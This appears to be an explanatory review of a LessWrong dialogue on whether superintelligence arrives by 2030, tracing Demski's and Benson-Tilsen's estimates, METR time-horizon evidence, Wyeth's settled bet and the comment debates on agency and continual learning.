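The forecasts behind *AI 2027* changed several times. The scenario has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, his co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

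Their forecasts then got shorter. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the date when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines slightly again, using a new method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

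The largest change followed METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

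AI 2027's update shouldn't count as evidence separate from METR's estimate, because it relies on that estimate. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, most of the reason for the November revision disappears.

### Why the forecast bunches before 2030

Demski's yearly risk drops sharply after 2030, partly because the labs can't keep adding computing power as fast as they have been. He quoted an analysis by Vladimir Nesov in which the raw computing power of a leading training system grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. By 2028 to 2030, keeping up that pace would take trillions of dollars and more electricity than the labs could get, and they couldn't build the computers quickly enough.

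If the labs had spent that much by 2030 and nothing "crazy" had happened, Demski would be less confident that deep learning can produce superintelligence at all.

Benson-Tilsen found this shape baffling and asked, "Why no smear?" Current methods might need no change, a little tweaking, or a good deal more, and he saw no reason to jump from "we just need 30 times more computing power" to "it could be decades". In the comments he agreed that the yearly risk could fall as people learn that an approach has failed. But he argued that the fall should be gradual, because resources may take longer than planned to put to use and insights may take longer to implement.

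Demski replied that his uncertainty about how much computing power is needed was also smooth, and that the sudden part was the money and talent running out.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how much each reason contributes. Suppose there are even odds that present methods suffice, with a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030 if they do and none if they don't. The total chance by 2030 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If nothing has come by then, the probability that present methods suffice becomes

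(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%.

If the 60% is spread evenly over five years, the risk is a constant 17% or so a year, provided the methods suffice. The overall risk then falls gradually, as Benson-Tilsen said it should, from about 8.4% in the first year to 4.8% in the sixth, a drop of less than half. For the risk to fall sharply, as Demski argues, most of the drop would have to come from the slowdown in computing power.

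There was little sign of a slowdown by 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculatively estimates that Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model with around 10²⁷ operations, roughly on the long-run trend. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Labs could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but not once it was a large part. At Anthropic, at least, progress was still speeding up in October 2026.

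METR found that computing power does not explain this acceleration, which makes Demski's cliff look less steep. If AI systems doing research are now driving progress, that progress need not collapse when hardware growth slows, though running those systems also takes hardware.

### From 50% to 30%

Demski lowered his estimate after finishing Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post and thinking through the next few years step by step. He had asked Benson-Tilsen at what point he disagreed with AI 2027, and Benson-Tilsen said it was roughly when AI has ideas good enough to lead to AGI. So Demski started this exercise with advances that didn't need such ideas.

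Demski expected a steady rise in what he called "conceptual resolution", the amount of detail a model can handle before it starts making mistakes. Image generators, for example, could draw one or two people well but still got limbs wrong in a crowd. He also expected LLMs to get better at using tools, which gets around some of these limits, as a calculator does for long multiplication. They would also be able to work with more text at once. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept having to summarize what had happened to save space, and so failed to notice that it was going in circles.

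AI 2027 has these advances set off an intelligence explosion, probably between 2027 and 2030. Demski asked himself whether that was plausible. The labs had found a major new training method only about once every two years. He had been counting on AI to make such changes more frequent, but that left time for only one or two more before AI itself had to become a significant help. For an explosion before 2030, he concluded, one of two things must be true:

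- one or two more changes in training are enough to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation;
- scaling alone gets there before the money runs out around 2028.

He was not sure that either was plausible, and came down to "something like 30%".

Demski had said earlier in the dialogue that if nothing changed by July 2030 except the size of training runs, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance. So at least two-thirds of his 30% has to come from new methods. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how to reach even 30%. He thought it required both that current AI is close and that the labs are making the relevant kind of progress, and he had not heard a good case for either.

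In his closing thoughts, Demski imagined a world two years in the future where AI-assisted programming and mathematics mostly "just work", and gave a 30% chance that people in that world could build strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. If the 30% applies only in that world, his overall chance by 2030 should be somewhat lower.

The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the first of his two conditions. AI assistants have become a significant help at Anthropic, as he expected. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show whether those assistants are capable of major innovation.

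In the comments, Demski wrote that LLMs' skill at arithmetic seemed to collapse beyond about eight digits, while people's errors increase slowly, which inclined him somewhat towards longer timelines. He noted that LLMs were still smaller than a human brain, and that the difference in errors might shrink as they grew. He also expected labs to start training models seriously on games, and wrote that his timeline would lengthen significantly if LLMs still played below a child's level at the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon because people had already tuned their software for it and a lab could train on that one game.

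## How readers judged the exchange

Demski made his remark about games in a reply to Cole Wyeth, a LessWrong writer who studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Like Benson-Tilsen, Wyeth was puzzled by how confident people are in short timelines, but found Demski's arguments more persuasive and thought short timelines much more plausible than Benson-Tilsen did. Wyeth thought the dialogue left out the strongest argument against short timelines, which is that LLMs are "really, really bad at agency".

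### The agency objection

Wyeth used "agency" loosely to mean "doing stuff", as opposed to knowing things or reasoning them out. Whether an LLM reasons like an undergraduate or a graduate student is debatable, but Wyeth thought LLMs were plainly weak at getting things done, which a superintelligence would also have to do better than people.

Anthropic had put Claude in charge of a small vending business, and Wyeth thought its decisions were so terrible that a high-school student would easily have done better. Gemini had finished a Pokémon game, but its supporting software was changed during the game, which Wyeth counted as cheating. Claude 4 had barely improved on Claude 3 at the same task. METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially in many domains, and Wyeth granted that this was a reason to shorten timelines slightly. But the domains that needed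 more agency were generally years behind, and self-driving was improving much more slowly than the rest. Wyeth weakly suspected that serious research also depends on agency, in which case the same weakness would hold back original thinking.

Demski drew nearly the opposite lesson from Pokémon. He was impressed that Claude did as well as it did, since he believed nobody had trained it on anything similar. Another reader added that reinforcement learning for tool-using agents had only started working in late 2024. That reader expected to get a first reasonable look at the method from the models of 2026 and a clear one from those of 2027.

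Wyeth was not satisfied, because labs had been talking about LLM agents for years and a general agent ought to manage tasks that nobody trained it on. Wyeth also complained that many people expect everything to happen before 2030, yet excuse each failure by saying there hasn't been time to try properly. This complaint is fair against someone who is nearly certain of a short timeline, but it has less force against Demski's 30%, which leaves plenty of room for the training to fall short.

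Demski also explained the weakness more specifically, guessing that labs were still using crude algorithms that gave equal credit to every piece of text in a chain of reasoning. A model trained this way has to succeed by chance at least once before it can learn from the success, and on a long task that may never happen, though better algorithms could fix this.

Benson-Tilsen mostly rejected Wyeth's argument. He didn't think agency was a strong sign that AI would kill everyone within five years, or that its absence was a strong sign of safety. Chess programs beat people decades ago by searching through sequences of actions, and he called that "already enough agency to be very scary". He expected reinforcement learning to make some fairly easy gains, and would not have been very surprised if self-driving cars worked soon or AI took over jobs like managing vending machines. He thought doing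 something interesting in the real world requires forming new concepts, while "merely 'agentic'" tasks may not. Wyeth replied that agency at chess differs from agency in the world, which is why there are superhuman chess programs but no superhuman autonomous drones.

### Wyeth's test

Wyeth had said that competent agency in an AI would mean buying into short timelines "at 75% +". One reader asked what competent agency would look like, and suggested an AI that often completes messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week, and that checks with whoever set the task when something is unclear. Wyeth accepted this, but said that less would be enough to change sides. Time horizons on realistic software tasks would only have to pass 8 to 16 hours.

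METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) listed the figures from the summer of the dialogue: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Wyeth was therefore asking for about four to nine times Grok 4's horizon. Wyeth also bet Kokotajlo that horizons would level off before 8 hours.

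Kokotajlo won easily. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too conservative.

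Wyeth conceded the bet and wrote that very short timelines were now "more likely than not", with a long tail of later dates. This was a big change, though it fell short of the promised 75%, and Wyeth said METR's number was not the main reason for it. Wyeth had already admitted to underestimating how far reasoning models could scale.

The 12-hour figure is a rough estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been below Wyeth's bar. Cotra explained that METR had very few long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Success half the time is also a low standard for anyone who wants to rely on the result. Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes, about the same as earlier models'.

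The tasks are also less messy than the reader's example. METR (2026) noted in January that all of them are self-contained and none involves interacting with a person, whereas most months-long human projects need collaboration.

Two statistical studies looked at how much the trend depends on METR's methods. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For tasks shorter than 2 minutes or longer than 30, including the hours-long tasks that matter for Wyeth's test, Fithian found a relationship close to the one METR assumed.

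In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Even so, AI had very probably passed Wyeth's bar by November 2026, at least on tasks of METR's kind. From 12 hours in February, the time horizon would reach about 29 hours by November if it doubled every seven months, and about 57 hours, more than a working week, if it doubled every four. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom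 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects a similar split within software. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, models will succeed half the time at work that would take people years to decades, but 90% of the time only at work that would take hours or days.

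These results changed Wyeth's view a lot, but they should change Benson-Tilsen's much less. Benson-Tilsen had said in July 2025 that he expected gains of this kind, so treating them as weak evidence is not an excuse made after the fact. Before the bet was settled, another reader had also warned Wyeth that such gains might be weak evidence, because a person may need to build up an understanding of a problem to work on it for eight hours, while an LLM may be able to retrieve and adapt a stored solution. That reader thought LLMs might conceivably reach time horizons of more than a year and still not be AGI.

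### Shops and games

The result of Demski's test is harder to judge, because he didn't name a game or the child's age, and he had excluded Pokémon, the game people followed most closely. Late in 2025 Wyeth still considered making decisions in sequence, as in Pokémon, by far the biggest weakness of LLMs, and thought agents were not very useful outside coding. Wyeth added that this might be a passing problem with vision or with what the labs chose to train. *AI in 2025*, a review that the LessWrong user technicalities published that December, similarly reported that coding and search agents had arrived but other kinds had not made much progress. This points towards the longer timelines Demski said he would adopt. But he was asking about games in general, after labs had trained on them seriously, and it's unclear whether they had done so or whether Demski ever scored the test.

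Wyeth had guessed that finishing Pokémon takes about as much agency as a four-hour task. By that guess, Opus 4.5 should have been about good enough to finish the game. If models with four-hour horizons still needed elaborate help with it, then METR's software tasks measure something narrower than what Wyeth meant by agency.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who reviewed the evidence that AI progress was speeding up, described further shopkeeping experiments with newer vending-machine simulators and a real café and shop with AI managers. He still listed complex, real-world tasks among the things that models struggle with. So Wyeth's original examples have held up better than the software test Wyeth chose as a proxy for them.

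### How confident is "confident"?

Some of the disagreement in the comments came from the title. When Wyeth said the argument was only against high confidence in short timelines, Demski asked for numbers. Wyeth answered that high confidence means at least 75% and a short timeline means less than ten years, or around 2030 for the very short ones people were discussing.

Demski pointed out that he had stated 60%, 50% and 30% over the course of the debate, none of which is high by that definition, and asked whether Wyeth then had no disagreement with him. Wyeth replied that 60% by 2030 was still too high, but he gave up on the phrase and said "high credence" would be clearer for figures near or below 50%. If you know that your lottery ticket has one of three possible winning numbers, for example, you have an extraordinarily good ticket, but you wouldn't say you were highly confident of winning.

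Another commenter defended the looser usage, arguing that overconfidence only makes sense relative to a baseline. If the right probability is 0.001%, then 1% is very confident. Benson-Tilsen used the word in roughly this way. He said he would disagree with someone who gave 10% by 2030, but would struggle to find anything to discuss from that alone. At around 25%, he would expect to find a real disagreement behind the numbers and would start to think the other person's estimate led to bad decisions. On reflection, he thought even 10% might lead to bad decisions, because it probably implied something like 20% by 2035.

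Benson-Tilsen's thresholds are easier to understand as amounts of evidence. To go from his 1% to 10%, someone needs observations that are 11 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2030 than if it isn't. Reaching 25% takes a factor of 33, and Wyeth's 75% takes nearly 300. Two people can easily differ by a factor of 11 because of impressions that neither can put into words. A factor of 33 ought to come from something they can point to, which is what Benson-Tilsen kept asking Demski for. Demski's final 30% is still above 25%, so Benson-Tilsen still had reason to argue after Demski changed his mind.

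### Whack-a-mole

In the dialogue, Demski answered an analogy from Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in the original call. People who worry about AI safety often say that fixing an AI's bad behaviors one at a time is like playing whack-a-mole, because the underlying cause will keep producing new ones. Bagiński thought the same might be true of LLMs' abilities, with developers fixing one embarrassing failure after another but not the cause.

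Demski thought safety research differed from work on making AI more capable. Once an AI is superintelligent, the first safety problem that researchers miss can kill people, while researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. An AI also doesn't have to beat people at everything before it is able to kill them, so developers can reach that point without solving every capability problem.

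Bagiński granted the last point but thought retries were irrelevant, because the analogy was about whether fixing many separate failures would ever fix their common source. With unlimited time and money it might, but the claim under discussion was a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030. Bagiński admitted that the argument assumes such a source exists, and that it might be only an abstract fact about current AI that explains why it keeps failing.

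Demski then extended the whack-a-mole analogy, arguing that each failure developers fix makes their AI more capable, and a more capable AI helps them fix the next one faster. They can also look for patterns in the failures to find the source, perhaps very late in the process. A safety researcher can't rely on this approach. Bagiński found the argument somewhat compelling but suspected that this was because the outcome would be so bad, and still thought it rather unlikely that patching would be enough.

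METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, supports Demski's picture of mole-hunters who speed up. It is weak evidence on whether they are getting nearer to a common source. You would expect the poor results on judgment if there is a common source, but also if labs have found judgment harder to train because nobody can check the answers automatically.

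### Are memory and continual learning all that is missing?

One reader, Noosphere89, thought the source of LLMs' limits was easy to identify. An LLM's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, whereas a person's brain never stops changing. After training, an LLM can learn only from the text in front of it, and it has no long-term memory. Noosphere89 argued that insights rarely arrive complete. Someone gets a small result, remembers it, tests it and builds on it until it becomes a big one. An LLM forgets the small results, so it can't build on them. It also gets stuck in loops, as Claude did in Pokémon. Noosphere89 concluded that once you take these two gaps into account, there is "little mystery left to explain" about what LLMs can't do.

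Noosphere89 did not rely on LLMs overcoming this, and put the chance that they would not scale to better agency at about 52%. Even if LLMs stalled, Noosphere89 thought AGI would probably come in the 2030s, because researchers would by then be able to run many experiments with as much computing power as a human brain. Noosphere89 also conceded that a system with continual learning and long-term memory might no longer count as an LLM.

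Demski doubted the diagnosis. He had pointed to LLMs' arithmetic breaking down on long numbers, and could not see why continual learning would help with that when more training data had helped only modestly. LLMs seemed to him to need better learning, meaning the ability to generalize further from fewer examples, whether or not they learned continually.

Benson-Tilsen was much harsher, telling Noosphere89 that the reasoning made "absolutely zero sense and you should stop." Since his 2023 post, he had been objecting to "we just need X" arguments, in which someone notices one thing that current AI lacks, can't think of another obstacle, and concludes that supplying the missing thing would give us AGI. He said that brains do learn continually, but that neurons also implement a Turing machine (a general-purpose computer), and nobody should infer that anything else that implements one is smart.

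Lucius Bushnaq, another reader, evidently found this too combative. Benson-Tilsen denied that it was, and complained that Noosphere89 had repeated the same line of reasoning at length "without giving any arguments". Bushnaq replied that Noosphere89 had given an argument, even if a bad one, by setting out a model of why these two things might be the only remaining bottlenecks. Bushnaq did not think the reply had helped the discussion.

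Bushnaq was right about the reply, and Benson-Tilsen was mostly right about the argument. The account of how insights accumulate is a decent reason to think that memory is necessary, but it doesn't show that memory is enough. A system that remembers everything still has to recognize which of its small results are worth building on, and that may be the ability Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs lack. Noosphere89 could reasonably answer that people learn this too, through the same kind of accumulation, but the two of them never argued about it.

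### Length, and where the dialogue went next

Wyeth felt no need to apologize for not reading the whole dialogue, because it "eventually seems to cycle and become unproductive". Others were warmer, and one thanked the pair for modeling good discussion of a complicated subject. The length did cause a problem in the comments, where Benson-Tilsen had to remind Noosphere89 that the dialogue had already covered a similar objection, since he was talking about the whole system that produces an LLM as well as the finished model.

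A few readers thought the two had picked the wrong question. One said that people on a site about existential risk should ask when AI will become *dangerous* before asking when it will become superhuman, and that people had built the present systems without really understanding them. Another observed that very few humans advance the frontier of a field. If it takes a billion people to produce one who does, perhaps AI needs only enough attempts to succeed once. Benson-Tilsen answered that all humans share the core mechanism, so sampling many humans differs from sampling many systems that lack it. A laptop that wrote and ran a random program every five minutes would eventually produce an AGI, he said, but that doesn't help predict when.

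Benson-Tilsen linked to the dialogue from three of his posts in late 2025: *The problem of graceful deference*, *The Bughouse Effect* and a case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project. He had complained about deference on timelines since 2023, and the genomics project needs decades, which it would have if his forecast is right.

*AI in 2025* also links to the dialogue, and opens by saying that informed people disagree about whether LLMs can lead to AGI. Its position is between Benson-Tilsen's and Demski's. By its three preferred measures, AI improved at least as fast in 2025 as in the earlier years of LLMs. But it suggests that labs were mostly extending training to more kinds of task, and that the models were not generalizing much further than before. It describes the year's AI-assisted mathematics as new implications of known facts and techniques, nearly always found with a good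 deal of human steering. The point about human steering went out of date within months, when AI systems solved most of the First Proof problems without help.
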